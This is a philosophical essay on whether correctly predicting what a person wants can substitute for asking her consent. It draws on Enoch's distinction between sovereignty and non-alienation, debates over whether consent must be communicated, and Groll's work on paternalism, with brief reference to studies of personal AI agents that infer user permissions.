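# Whether an accurate prediction of what someone wants can replace asking them

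## What it means to act on a prediction instead of asking

Consent is the ordinary way one person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong her, such as touching her body, using her belongings or spending her money. The usual way to get it is to ask. But people can often work out what someone wants from her past choices, her remarks about similar matters, or what people like her tend to choose, and then they may act without asking. Spouses and old friends do this constantly, and mostly nobody minds. In other settings the practice is less accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, medicine moved during the twentieth century from an ethos of trust in the doctor's decisions to one that puts patients in charge of their own care. The problem has recently become a practical one for personal AI agents, programs that shop, book and send messages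 for a user. They must either interrupt her repeatedly for permission or guess what she would allow.

The philosophical question is whether correctly guessing what someone wants can replace asking her. If it can, a person who gets exactly what she would have chosen has no grounds for complaint. Otherwise, someone has wronged her while giving her what she wanted, and that wrong needs an explanation.

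### The central case

Tom needs a book from the shelf in Nora's office. Nora is making tea down the corridor. Tom knows she has finished with the book, likes lending, and has said yes every time he has asked to borrow one. She has never told him to help himself. He takes the book and returns it that evening. If he had asked, she would have said yes.

Helen is awake while a dermatologist removes a mole from her forearm under local anaesthetic. He notices a second mole in the numbed area that looks slightly suspicious. He has treated Helen for years and knows that she hates return visits and has always preferred removal to waiting. He removes the second mole without asking her, though asking would have taken ten seconds and she would have said yes. The wound heals well.

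In both stories, someone could easily have asked a competent adult what she wanted but instead acted on a correct prediction. This may be called the central case. One story concerns property and the other a body, and the same answer may not suit both. In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) argues that people can always withdraw consent to the use of their bodies, because such consent exists partly to protect bodily integrity. She doubts that a single theory covers both bodies and property. Bodily cases also differ from one another. A doctor may need no consent to study a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk, but examining his testicles without consent is a serious transgression, even though both examinations are meant to detect cancer.

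### Three cases that resemble it

Much of the everyday suspicion of people who claim to know what others want comes from cases in which they are wrong. If Helen would rather have kept the second mole, she can complain that the dermatologist did something to her body that she did not want. Any real predictor makes such mistakes, and one that is right about 95 patients in 100 leaves five with a procedure they would have turned down. The harder question is whether the other 95, who would have agreed, have any complaint. The question is clearest if the dermatologist also had good grounds for the prediction, because a patient may fairly object to the risk a doctor took by guessing wildly, even if the guess was right.

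When someone has been asked and has said no, anyone who goes ahead overrides her decision. The philosopher David Enoch gives the example of his daughter, who is worried about his health and keeps hold of the salt at dinner when he insists on having it. Enoch (2017) argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that what he would have decided under other conditions is then irrelevant, because the decision is his and he has made it. He calls this final say "sovereignty" and distinguishes it from "non-alienation", which is a person's life going in line with her own deep commitments. In cases of refusal, predictions are usually about something else, such as how the person will feel later. For example, patients may one day refuse treatments that a reliable algorithm predicts they will be glad to have had. Whether later gladness can outweigh a present refusal is a hard question,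 but it doesn't arise for Helen, because she refused nothing.

People are most often tempted to treat a prediction as permission when asking is impossible. When an unconscious patient in an emergency room needs a blood transfusion, doctors give it, and the natural justification is that she would have agreed. Doctors also can't get a decision from patients who have permanently lost the ability to make one. Researchers have proposed patient preference predictors for these patients, tools that estimate which treatment the patient would have chosen. In both cases the alternative to a good guess is a worse guess, but Helen could have answered for herself.

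Someone can give permission without saying anything at the time, and then there is no need to predict what they want. When a nurse approaches with a syringe and the patient holds still, the patient's stillness counts by convention as consent. Ethicists call this tacit consent. If Nora had once told Tom to take whatever he liked, that would also have been real permission, given in advance. In the central case, Nora has given neither kind of permission.

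### Authorizing, wanting and predicting

Philosophers describe consent as a normative power, an ability to change what other people may or must do by one's own say-so. Promising and forgiving are the other standard examples. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, contrasts such powers with the way events ordinarily change people's reasons. A boulder that falls onto a path gives a walker a reason to swerve without anyone willing it, whereas someone who consents changes the situation by intending to change it.

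This kind of consent changes a relation between two particular people by releasing one of them from a duty, as Dougherty (2021) explains in *Consent*. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, adds that the duty was owed to the consenter herself, so that, other things being equal, the other person no longer wrongs her by doing what she agreed to. Owens (2011), in *The possibility of consent*, argues that people have reason to want this power because they have an interest in controlling rights and obligations, their own and those of the people around them. For example, Tom owes Nora a duty not to walk off with her books, and she can cancel it with a word. His knowledge that she *would* cancel it may well give him reasons to take them, but it does not seem to release him from the duty, because she has not done anything.

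This contrast depends partly on whether consent needs an outward act. Some philosophers hold that consent is a state of mind, so a perceptive enough observer could detect consent that already exists. Others hold that it must be expressed. Chang notes that consenting, like promising, seems to need communication, whereas forgiving can be done silently, as when a dying man alone in a hospital room forgives an old enemy. If consent is a state of mind, predicting is closer to asking, but the two still differ in the central case. Helen has not noticed the second mole, so she has no state of mind about its removal to detect, only a readiness to say yes if the matter came up.

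Preference inference is working out what a person wants from evidence about her, without asking her about the matter at hand. It can support asking as well as replace it. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) presents a model that estimates which actions a given user would allow an AI agent to take, learning from the few permission decisions that users have made. Some actions presuppose others (an agent that may place an order must also have access to the credit card), so the model is designed never to predict a permission without the permissions it depends on. It is meant to produce a batch of actions that the user would probably approve, so that she still makes the decision but can approve them together.

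A person can also want something without permitting someone else to get it for her. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) describes an agent that knows a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and finds a discounted wide-toed sneaker that closely matches her taste. Whether it should buy the pair without checking also depends on how much is known about the shoe, whether she can return it, how the price compares with what she usually pays, and whether the urgency is real. The researchers had fifteen people play shoppers with given profiles and choose the furthest step they would allow the agent to take. When all of these factors favoured buying, participants let the agent buy automatically in 26 of 63 judgments, told it to confirm first in 33, and told it not to buy in four. The participants weren't spending their own money, and most came from the researchers' own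 circle, so the proportions deserve little weight, but people clearly do distinguish between wanting something and permitting its purchase. They also draw this distinction differently for different acts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) offered participants the same three choices ("do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never") for errands ranging from paying a small necessary fee to posting a public update that the user had not requested.

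If Tom predicts that Nora would give permission, instead of predicting what she wants, he is still relying on a prediction, and it can be correct without settling whether she minds not being asked. Enoch mentions a case, which he owes to Japa Pallikkathayil, of an absent colleague who would gladly lend his book to anyone who asked but would resent anyone who took it without asking. The central case assumes that Nora is happy for Tom to have the book and would say yes. It leaves open whether she minds his not asking, because people disagree about whether a person's resentment at not having had a say shows that someone wronged her or is just one more preference to predict correctly.

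Competence, which doctors also call decision-making capacity, is the ability to understand and make the decision in question. In medicine, consent counts only if the patient has capacity, has adequate information and decides voluntarily. If she lacks capacity, doctors follow her advance directive or turn to a proxy. If she has it, then under the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent, a substantial intervention in her body without her consent is impermissible unless others are in severe danger, even if it would help her and her physicians recommend it. Helen is competent, so the dermatologist cannot say that somebody had to decide for her.

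The dermatologist might seem paternalistic, which means acting for a person's good in a way that puts one's own judgment or agency in place of hers. Whether he was depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* begins with interference against a person's will, and he did nothing against Helen's. Its fuller analysis has three conditions: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests or values. "Without her consent" is deliberately weaker than "against her will", since she may not know what he is doing. Helen's case then depends on whether he interfered with her liberty or autonomy, the condition that is hardest to pin down, according to the entry. *Internal and External Paternalism* has a wider definition, which interference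 with someone's decision-making can satisfy. It is a better fit for a doctor who made Helen's decision for her. No version fits Tom, who took the book because he wanted to read it, not for Nora's good. If he wronged her at all, the explanation has to be something other than paternalism.

### What a correct prediction might do

The most familiar argument for asking is that people are the best judges of their own good. It goes back to John Stuart Mill, and the medical version is roughly that patients know their own interests and care about them far more than doctors do, and that medical training does little to prepare anyone to know what a patient values outside medicine. This is an argument about reliability, so a reliable predictor weakens it. If a model could predict Helen's choice as reliably as she could state it, the argument would give no reason to ask her. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*,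 finds two lines of thought in Mill, one utilitarian and one that gives free choice an absolute value, and holds that the utilitarian line can establish only a presumption against interference. Better prediction weakens that presumption but doesn't affect the argument from free choice. Assuming the prediction is correct therefore helps show whether any objection remains once error is removed, even if no predictor ever fully meets that assumption.

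A correct prediction might make the act permissible. Tom could then take Helen's book, and she would have no more reason to complain than if she had said yes. People usually mean something like this when they defend themselves by saying "she would have agreed". Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can reach the same verdict more directly, because the results seem to be the same as if someone had asked, only sooner.

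A more modest possibility is that the prediction makes the act less wrong without making it right. Enoch illustrates this with boxing. Someone who thinks it wrong to punch even a willing opponent will still think it worse to punch a man who never agreed to fight. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes a similar distinction about a person whose family punished her whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment, and who now offers someone an ornament. On this view, taking the ornament is wrong, but perhaps less wrong than taking it unoffered. If correct predictions work the same way, the dermatologist still wronged Helen, but less than a colleague who never considered her wishes would have.

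Alternatively, the prediction may only be evidence of what the person would say. Enoch compares this to asking what Jesus would do. A believer can treat the answer as a sign of the right course without supposing that it makes the course right. Enoch allows that a prediction may serve only as evidence in low-stakes cases, such as gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake her at the last stop. On this view, Tom's prediction is evidence of how Nora would probably answer. That is useful to someone who cannot reach her, but much less useful to Tom, who can get better evidence by walking down the corridor and asking her.

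Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Only arguments from cases like Nora's and Helen's directly address whether a wrong remains when everything has gone well, and they rely on judgments that vary from reader to reader. Court decisions about beneficial but unauthorized treatment show what judges have counted as a wrong and what damages they thought it deserved, though courts also have reasons of proof and deterrence that don't apply to a friend borrowing a book. Measurements of accuracy help establish whether anyone can justifiably say "I knew she would agree", but not whether that is a defence. Experiments can test whether people will give up money to decide for themselves, and surveys can record what they think of someone who predicts their choices instead of asking. Both reveal preferences, which a predictor could also try to predict. Existing policies such as opt-out organ donation,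 which treats silence as agreement, show how far institutions already rely on presumed agreement and how easily people who disagree can opt out.

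## Whether "she would have agreed" can count as consent

Tom and the dermatologist would probably both defend themselves by saying "she would have agreed". They might mean that she had already agreed in her own mind and that they had noticed. Or they might admit that she hadn't agreed, but hold that it is enough that she would have. The first defence works only if consent can exist without being expressed, so it depends partly on what consent is.

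### Attitudes and expressions

Philosophers mostly agree that consent releases someone from a duty, but they disagree about how a person gives it. On the mental-state view, a person consents just by forming a certain attitude, and telling the other person only lets him know that he has permission. Dougherty lists several candidates for the attitude in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (2019). Heidi Hurd takes it to be an intention that the other person do the act, Larry Alexander an intention to forgo any complaint, Peter Westen a kind of acquiescence, and Kimberly Ferzan a decision that the act is "ok with me". On any of these versions, someone could in principle find out that a person has consented without her telling him, much as he might find out that she is hungry.

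Dougherty defends the behavioural view. He argues that consent always requires some public behaviour, and that where the stakes are high this behaviour must be communication. One of his reasons concerns accountability. Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, reports his argument that a person whose consent someone has violated must be able to confront him and expect him to make it up to her. This requires a common belief, meaning that both believe she did not consent and each believes that the other believes it. Creating a common belief takes public behaviour, and typically communication. The dermatologist and Helen have no such common belief. He is confident that she would agree, but she doesn't know that he is relying on her agreement, so she cannot correct him if he is wrong.

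The two views disagree about someone who has privately decided to say yes. Suppose Helen, unlike in the original story, sees the dermatologist frown at the second mole, guesses what he is thinking, and silently decides that he may remove it. He removes it before she can speak. On the mental-state view, he had her consent. If he didn't know of her decision, he was still to blame for going ahead, much as a man who takes an umbrella he believes is someone else's is to blame even if it turns out to be his own. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, rely on this distinction between wronging someone and being to blame, and hold that Dougherty is right about promises but wrong about consent. On Dougherty's view, the dermatologist acted without consent, because Helen had done nothing to give it.

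Dougherty softens this verdict by separating whether an act is permissible, which is a yes-or-no matter, from how bad it is, which comes in degrees. He imagines a couple who each want to sleep with the other and inwardly intend to make no complaint, but are too shy to show it. If they go ahead, the sex is non-consensual on his view, yet far less serious than sex with someone who is unwilling. He allows that the most serious sexual offences are those in which the person lacks this inward attitude, whatever they did or did not express. Ferzan, from the opposing camp, thinks a man who swims in a willing neighbour's pool without asking her is disrespectful, but doubts that disrespect of this kind is the main wrong in rape. The two camps therefore agree that an act is much less bad if the person was privately willing, but disagree about whether any wrong remains.

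Analogies have not settled whether consent must be communicated. Dougherty compares consent with promising, which clearly needs communication. Alexander compares it with abandoning property. He imagines that Jane leaves an unreliable lawn mower in her driveway, intending never to claim it again, and Jim takes it in the belief that it is still hers. Alexander holds that Jim has attempted theft but not committed it, since Jane had already given the mower up in her mind. Dougherty answers with Harriet, who leaves a scarf at a party, privately decides it isn't worth going back for, and then changes her mind and writes to arrange a time to collect it. If her private decision had ended her ownership, she would now be asking for a gift, which seems wrong. But the example is a stronger objection to mental abandonment than to mental consent, because abandonment is final and people can usually withdraw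 consent before anyone acts on it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, objects to both analogies because anyone who models consent on promising has already assumed that it needs communication, and anyone who models it on abandonment has already assumed that it does not.

One of Dougherty's remarks about property helps with Tom's case. He suspects that the rules for using other people's things depend partly on a society's conventions, and he warns against applying conclusions about property to bodies. Conventions about borrowing can be generous. The Indian Penal Code of 1860, since replaced, contained a very similar example, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 403(b) in The Indian Penal Code, 1860*. A goes into the library of his friend Z while Z is away and takes a book without express consent. If A was under the impression that he had Z's implied consent to take it to read,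 he has not committed theft, though he commits an offence if he later sells it for his own benefit. The exemption depends on A's impression, not on whether Z would have agreed, so it protects an honest borrower without establishing that he had permission. The cases also differ because Z was away, whereas Nora was only down the corridor.

### Detecting a decision and predicting one

Renzo, who is close to the mental-state theorists, explains why their view mostly doesn't help someone who acts on a prediction, though it seems the most promising view for that purpose. He imagines a device that reliably reports other people's desires. If it told you that a friend would like you to have her car, you would still have to wait, because she might decide not to authorize what she desires. He then imagines a device that lights up when she forms the attitude of waiving her claim to the car. Once it lights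 up, he finds it hard to see why you should wait for her to say anything. Her words would only be a more reliable report of something that has already happened.

Predicting someone's decision from her past choices and general outlook is different from using either device. *Inferring Consent Without Communication* (Gerver, 2020) describes Katya, who can save her neighbour's porch from a hurricane only by entering his property while he is abroad. People generally care a great deal about their porches, so she infers that he has waived his right to keep her out, or at least would like to. He has seen the news, so he can work out that she has inferred this. They seem to reach mutual understanding without exchanging a word.

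Renzo answers that Katya is acting on what she believes about her neighbour, not on his decision. If he had decided on a whim to keep everyone off his land, even in a hurricane, she would have drawn the same inference. Consent is supposed to make people's conduct follow what the person has actually decided, even when the decision is out of character. Renzo thinks Katya may well be right to prop up the porch, since she cannot reach her neighbour and has good reason to expect his approval, but he denies that she acts with the neighbour's consent.

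Renzo then considers a harder version, in which that inference matches people's decisions more often over the long run than reading the signs of each decision does. He grants this for the sake of argument and still prefers the signs, because he thinks autonomy is something to respect in the person at hand, not something to maximize over many cases. Anyone who doubts that will find his account of consent less compelling, since accuracy was the obvious reason to care about the signs. But his distinction does identify something that even a very accurate predictor leaves out, which is that a person's yes ordinarily brings about the permission. Tom would have made the same prediction on a day when Nora had decided, for no reason he could have foreseen, to lend nothing.

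Renzo thinks a private decision can matter even when nobody responds to it. He describes a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car. The father cannot reach him, and he wants neither to be the victim of a theft nor to see his son become a thief, so he inwardly waives his claim to the money. Renzo holds that this works, so the son no longer commits the particular wrong of taking money without consent, though he is still disrespectful. But the consent is "defective", because consent should guide what other people do, and the father has instead adjusted his will to what his son was going to do anyway. Defective consent leaves what Renzo calls a moral remainder, such as a duty to apologize, explain or make amends, even though the father no longer has a claim to any of these.

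If Nora glanced through the office door, saw Tom reaching for the book and thought "fine, let him", then on Renzo's account her consent would be defective, and Tom might owe her an explanation. If she found out only that evening and told him it was fine, she would be too late to consent. Renzo argues that nobody can consent to something that has already happened, because people could then change at will whether a finished act had been permissible. She could still forgive him, or tell him that she sees nothing to forgive.

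A mental-state theorist might still find consent in the central case by appealing to a standing attitude. Friends sometimes privately make general decisions, such as "Tom can have any book he likes". If Nora had made one, Tom would have had something to detect and, on this view, would have had her permission. But a habit of saying yes is not such a decision. Nora may be fond of lending and still expect to settle each request as it comes. And because the Helen of the original story never noticed the second mole, a device that detected consent would not light up.

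The defence may survive this, because something that is not consent might still have some of the moral effects of consent. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* gives this idea some support, since it holds that the role of turning prohibitions into permissions does not identify any single phenomenon as consent. People who appeal to hypothetical consent usually admit that the person gave no permission, but hold that the fact that she would have given it makes a moral difference of its own.

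### Two objections to hypothetical consent

The simplest objection is that hypothetical consent cannot replace actual consent. Consent is a power, and a power has its effect only when someone exercises it. Enoch compares relying on hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions, or claiming a medal for a race one would have won. Philosophers usually trace the objection to Ronald Dworkin (a different Dworkin from the one who wrote on paternalism), who in 1975 criticized John Rawls for testing principles of justice by what people would agree to in an imagined bargaining situation. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is not a pale form of contract but no contract at all. The same seems to hold for Helen. If she was entitled to forbid the dermatologist to cut the second mole until she lifted the ban, it is hard to see how he can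 rely on the fact that she would have lifted it.

Another objection is that hypothetical consent does no real work. An unconscious patient would have agreed to a blood transfusion because she wants to go on living and cares about her family and her projects. These look like good enough reasons to give her the blood, so her agreement seems to drop out. Enoch sets this worry out as the Transitivity Argument:

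1. The treatment is permissible in virtue of the fact that the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive, so if A holds in virtue of B and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. The treatment is therefore permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Hypothetical consent therefore does no work in justifying the treatment.

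Step 2 may not always describe the same kind of relation as step 1. If the patient would have agreed only out of blind obedience to doctors, that obedience would cause her to agree but might do nothing to justify giving her blood. The argument would then use "in virtue of" in two different senses. Enoch notices this gap but does not rely on it, since in many examples a person's reasons for agreeing are good.

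Enoch combines the two objections into a dilemma, using a distinction from Jeremy Waldron. Waldron divides consent theories in politics into those that use consent to show that a person's will was engaged and those that use it to show that she had good reasons. If hypothetical consent matters because of the will, Dworkin's objection applies, because her will *would* have been engaged but was not. If it matters because of her reasons, the Transitivity Argument applies, because those reasons can justify the act without appeal to her consent.

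### Enoch's reply

Enoch accepts the Transitivity Argument as far as step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. He points out that the same reasoning would wrongly rule out chemical explanations in biology, since biological facts hold in virtue of chemical facts and chemical facts hold in virtue of physical ones. Solubility, for example, is multiply realizable, meaning that different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of these structures would have had the same effect on an organism, solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does, because it is what the cases have in common.

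Hypothetical consent may play the same role as solubility. A patient might agree to a transfusion out of fear of death, love of life, duty to her family, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If treating her is permissible in roughly all and only the cases in which she would agree, whatever her motive, then the fact that she would agree explains the permission in a way that no single motive does. Enoch adds that a consideration can be a reason for one person and not another. Her joy in life may be her reason to accept the blood, while the doctor's reason for thinking he may give it is that she would accept it.

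Enoch acknowledges that this reply doesn't prove that hypothetical consent matters. It sets a test for any theory on which it does, and some hypothetical conditions make the test easier to pass than others. Asking what a citizen would have agreed to had he been *rational* is already asking about good reasons for agreeing, so the agreement itself seems to add nothing. "Had she been conscious" and "had she known the bridge was unsafe" rely much less on such reasons. The condition in the central case, "had he asked", relies on them even less, because Tom is predicting what Nora would say as she is. The Transitivity Argument is therefore only a small problem for him. His main problem is the objection that nobody exercised the power.

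Enoch responds to that objection by asking what actual consent is for. He argues that idealizing is legitimate when the ideal version serves the purpose that made people care about the actual thing. Hypothetical water fails because people want water to quench their thirst, which hypothetical water can't do. Whether hypothetical consent fails should depend on the purposes actual consent serves, and there may be more than one.

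### Needles and religious conviction

He looks for those purposes by comparing patients who need a transfusion. The Conscious Christian Scientist refuses because her religion, as Enoch describes it, forbids transfusions. The Conscious Anxious Patient refuses because he is afraid of needles. Each has an unconscious counterpart who would have refused for the same reason. Another unconscious patient, the ordinary one, would gladly have accepted. Enoch judges that doctors may transfuse the ordinary patient and the Unconscious Anxious Patient. He is unsure about the others, but confident that treating the Christian Scientist is more problematic than treating the anxious patient, whether or not they are conscious.

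The simplest version of hypothetical consent cannot explain this difference, since both unconscious patients would have refused. Adding "if they had been rational" doesn't help, because Enoch can stipulate that a rational Christian Scientist would have lost her faith just as a rational anxious patient would have lost his fear. Asking whether they would be glad afterwards doesn't help either, because Enoch thinks the difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist's religion allowed her to be perfectly happy about the transfusion once it was over. He also rejects Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that if doctors should not treat the Christian Scientist, this is because the treatment would be bad for her. The treatment could be good for her on the whole, and her religion could still forbid it.

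Enoch explains the difference by how deep each refusal goes. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse, and she also wants to be someone who refuses. The anxious patient may regard his fear as an affliction and wish that it didn't control him. Enoch is drawing on Harry Frankfurt, who analysed identifying with a desire in terms of higher-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have and act on. Giving the Christian Scientist blood is a kind of assault on her self in a way that giving it to the anxious patient is not. Most of the problem with treating the anxious patient disappears once he passes out, since nobody has to hold him down, but the Christian Scientist's commitment is as deep after she passes out as it was before.

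Actual consent often protects the value at stake here, non-alienation. A correct judgment about what someone would accept under conditions that bring out the commitments she identifies with can protect it too. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can be a perfectly good substitute for actual consent when people seek consent for this purpose.

A critic could reply that deep commitments now settle the matter and that hypothetical consent again makes no difference. Enoch tests this with a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is as sincere as the others but would give in and ask for the blood if he were conscious and facing death. This patient's commitments count against the transfusion, even though he would consent to it. Enoch has no clear intuition about the case, but thinks it differs from those of both the steadfast believer and the non-believer, which suggests that commitments and hypothetical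 consent both count. He doesn't much mind which account is right, because the one based on commitments would give a defender of hypothetical consent most of what she wants.

Even a deep and real commitment may not be enough. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's post on the Blog of the APA about self-denying generosity also describes a patient who chooses a risky operation because everything around her has taught her that only productive lives have value. The preference is her own, but Pettigrew thinks her signed consent is less than fully effective because unjust pressure left her few resources for forming a different preference. He contrasts her with a person who has a child under similar pressure, comes to value raising it through close attention, and later agrees to a second. He accepts the later consent as fully effective. If he is right, a predicted yes has at least the same weakness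 as the yes it predicts, because a predictor trained on the first patient's choices would reproduce the preference that unjust pressure had shaped.

### The salt, and who decides

The example of the salt at dinner shows that non-alienation is not all there is to autonomy. None of Enoch's deep commitments is at stake when his daughter holds on to the salt, yet he thinks she offends against his autonomy. He lacks sovereignty, which he thinks hypothetical consent cannot supply. Dworkin's remark is correct in such cases.

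Sovereignty also explains why "she said no, but she would have consented if..." can never make sex permissible. People care about alienation there too, which is one reason a superficial yes may not be enough, but they care most that each person has the final say. Enoch recognizes that people could say the same of any interference with the body, and he gives reasons for treating medicine somewhat differently. The reason for a transfusion is powerful and benevolent, and doctors may need only consent or even, in suitable conditions, just the absence of any objection, whereas people expect a positive attitude toward sex.

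Enoch does not discuss a case like Nora's or Helen's. Non-alienation, one of his two values, gives neither woman grounds for complaint, since what happened fitted her wishes and commitments. But this helps Tom and the dermatologist less than it appears to, because non-alienation matters most where something deep is at stake, as with the Christian Scientist. Lending Tom a book for an afternoon is about as far from the core of Nora's self as salt is from the core of Enoch's. If her permission matters here, it matters mainly because the book is hers to lend, which is a matter of sovereignty.

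One remaining difficulty is that the daughter defies a decision and Tom does not. Enoch writes cautiously that his autonomy suffers "at least after having asserted" it. On one reading, sovereignty is the right to have your decision stand once you have made it. The dermatologist then did not violate Helen's sovereignty, because she had made no decision about the second mole. This reading fits Enoch's remark that sovereignty no longer seems relevant in the same way once patients are unconscious, and his willingness to accept the absence of objection.

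His other examples fit it badly. A sleeping stranger has refused nothing, yet sovereignty plainly protects her from sexual contact. (Enoch does allow that someone in a long relationship may perhaps wake a partner with a touch that would otherwise need actual consent.) He also holds that a dictatorship would remain one even if its policies matched all its subjects' deep commitments, and these subjects need never have voted against anything. In both cases people have no say, whether or not anyone contradicts them. It seems better to understand sovereignty as a claim to decide a matter oneself when one is able to. That also explains why unconsciousness changes so much for the patients in the emergency room, since nobody could have left the decision to them, while the dermatologist could have left it to Helen but made it for her. Her silence doesn't help him either, because not objecting means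 something only if the person knows what is about to happen and has a chance to speak.

One objection to this reading is that it counts too many acts as wrongs. A husband who orders his wife's usual coffee without asking has decided something for her, but hardly anyone would say he wronged her. However, he has not used her body or her property, and she can still decide whether to drink the coffee. In the mole case, the woman learns of the decision only when it is too late to change it. Tom's case falls between the two, since he uses something that belongs to Nora but can return it in minutes. If he wronged her, the wrong was slight, and the conventions between friends may well mean that he did not wrong her at all.

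David Estlund's theory of normative consent cannot make up for the missing decision when the person could legitimately have refused. The theory, which he designed for political authority, holds that if a person wrongly refuses to accept an authority, her refusal is null and she is under the authority as if she had consented. *Normative consent and authority* takes up the objection that nobody can wrongly refuse what nobody has proposed, and replies by considering people who had no opportunity to refuse but would have acted wrongly if they had refused. If the reply works, it is not always necessary to ask. But the theory doesn't help the dermatologist, because Helen could have kept her second mole without wronging anyone. Nora may likewise turn down a request for a book. These decisions are theirs because they are free to decide either way.

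### The colleague who minds

Japa Pallikkathayil describes an absent colleague who would happily lend his book but resents anyone's taking it without asking. The case looks like a counterexample to every defence of this kind, because the borrower predicts the answer correctly and still does something the owner objects to. In a footnote, Enoch suggests changing the test. A borrower in doubt should ask what an ideal adviser to the colleague would recommend that people do to him as he actually is, rather than what he would say if asked. The adviser knows that the colleague minds being bypassed, and would presumably recommend leaving the book on the shelf. Enoch thinks that in the case of sex, an ideal adviser would refuse on a person's behalf if she had not actually consented.

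With this change, the prediction can also cover whether someone wants their sovereignty respected. The colleague's wish to be asked is a fact about him, like his taste in novels, so a good enough predictor would include it and advise against taking the book without asking, even if it predicted that he would say yes.

But the change doesn't settle whether an owner who doesn't mind, as Nora may not, has a complaint. If sovereignty matters only because people care about it, an easygoing Nora has none, and the colleague has one only because he happens to care, like an owner who hates seeing his books read in the bath. If he instead has a claim to be asked, his resentment is a response to what the borrower did, and Nora has the same claim even though she would never press it. The claim view seems closer to how people regard such resentment, since most would think the colleague justified, if a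 little touchy, and would not see his annoyance as just another taste for his friends to cater to. That is some evidence of a claim, but not strong evidence, because a convention of asking in his department would produce the same reaction.

Enoch allows that non-alienation may be the fundamental value. Sovereignty, or having the last say, may then matter only because it usually goes along with a life that fits one's commitments. But in Helen's case, her life fits her commitments just as well without her say. If sovereignty is derivative, her complaint is at most about what dermatologists would do if they made a habit of this. If sovereignty has value of its own, she has a complaint about this dermatologist and this mole, and we need a further account to explain why, such as Daniel Groll's account of the authority of a person's will.

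Enoch's later work suggests, but does not prove, that he leans towards independent value. In a 2020 article he holds that people live more autonomously the more control they have over their lives. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022), he assumes that, other things being equal, a life is better when the person's own values and choices have done much to shape it. Helen's values shaped what happened to her arm, because the dermatologist knew and followed them, but her choices did not, because he never gave her one to make.

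## Why acting unasked may disrespect a person who is well served

If Helen has a complaint about the second mole, it must be about how the dermatologist treated her, since things did not go badly for her. Several philosophers hold that one person can fail to respect another while doing what is good for her, and even while doing exactly what she wants. They disagree about what the failure is, and only some of their accounts apply to the central case.

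### Claims and concern

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall starts with the example of someone standing on your gouty toe. You could try to make him feel sorry for you, so that he sees your pain as a bad thing he happens to be well placed to end. Or you could tell him to get off, which you have the authority to demand, and his reason to move would come from that authority. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, calls such reasons "second-personal" because they depend on claims that one person has the authority to address to another. As Schaab explains in *Kant and the Second Person*, Darwall takes moral obligations in general to involve people's legitimate demands on one another.

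Respecting someone is different from caring about her. Caring about her means attending to what is good for her, including her wishes to the extent that satisfying them does her good, while respecting her means attending to what she is entitled to claim from you. Parents who spoon-feed vegetables to a protesting toddler may be caring for her very well, but they would insult her by doing the same when she was thirty.

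Darwall's idea applies to Helen even though she addressed no demand to anyone. People don't have to warn passers-by to keep off their toes before they have a claim against being stepped on, and they can press that claim, waive it or hold others to account for ignoring it. Helen had such a claim against being cut, and, as with Nora and her books, predicting that she would waive it did not waive it. This explains why Helen has something to complain about, but not how much the complaint matters when she would gladly have waived the claim.

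### Bob, Carl and Ernest

Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) uses a set of cases to distinguish respect from care. In one, Bob has had a stroke and will die without a surgically inserted feeding tube. He understands that the risks are small and the benefits large, but he refuses because he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk. If his doctor operates anyway, she is plainly acting paternalistically. On most definitions, this is because she acts against his will. Groll finds this idea, stated or implied, in five well-known definitions, and he thinks it puts the emphasis in the wrong place.

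One problem with defining paternalism as acting against someone's will is that people often have no will about the matter in hand. If Bob's doctor kept from him that he needed a tube and operated before he formed a view, it would be hard to deny that the doctor acted paternalistically. Groll also gives the example of Ernest, whose friend Sabina is secretly paying off his debts. Ernest would be very upset to find out, but Sabina is not opposing anything he wants, because it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this. A defender of the usual definitions can reply that an act also counts as against someone's will if they *would* have objected to it. Groll doesn't insist that this reply fails. But on the amended definition, the dermatologist did nothing paternalistic, because Helen would not have objected.

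Groll's other problem is that an act can match someone's wishes by luck. Suppose Ernest desperately wants Sabina to pay his debts but hasn't got round to asking. She pays them without considering whether he would like it. One might say that she still goes against his will, since he presumably wanted her to pay only with his permission. So Groll changes the story again. Ernest is now too embarrassed to ask, and he wants Sabina to make the problem go away without consulting him or considering his wishes. She does precisely that. Her act fits his will perfectly, but Groll still thinks it shows a paternalistic attitude, because what Ernest wanted played no part in determining what she did. He allows that some people won't call the act itself paternalistic.

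The dermatologist is better placed than Sabina because he removed the mole based on what he knew about Helen's wishes. But Groll's most important case suggests that acting unasked can be disrespectful even when good prediction keeps the agreement from being accidental. This time Bob's doctor withholds the tube because he doesn't want it. She has considered what would be best for him, counted his wish as part of his good, and concluded that on balance he shouldn't have the operation. When she tells him her decision, Bob is annoyed and says, "It was not your decision to make!"

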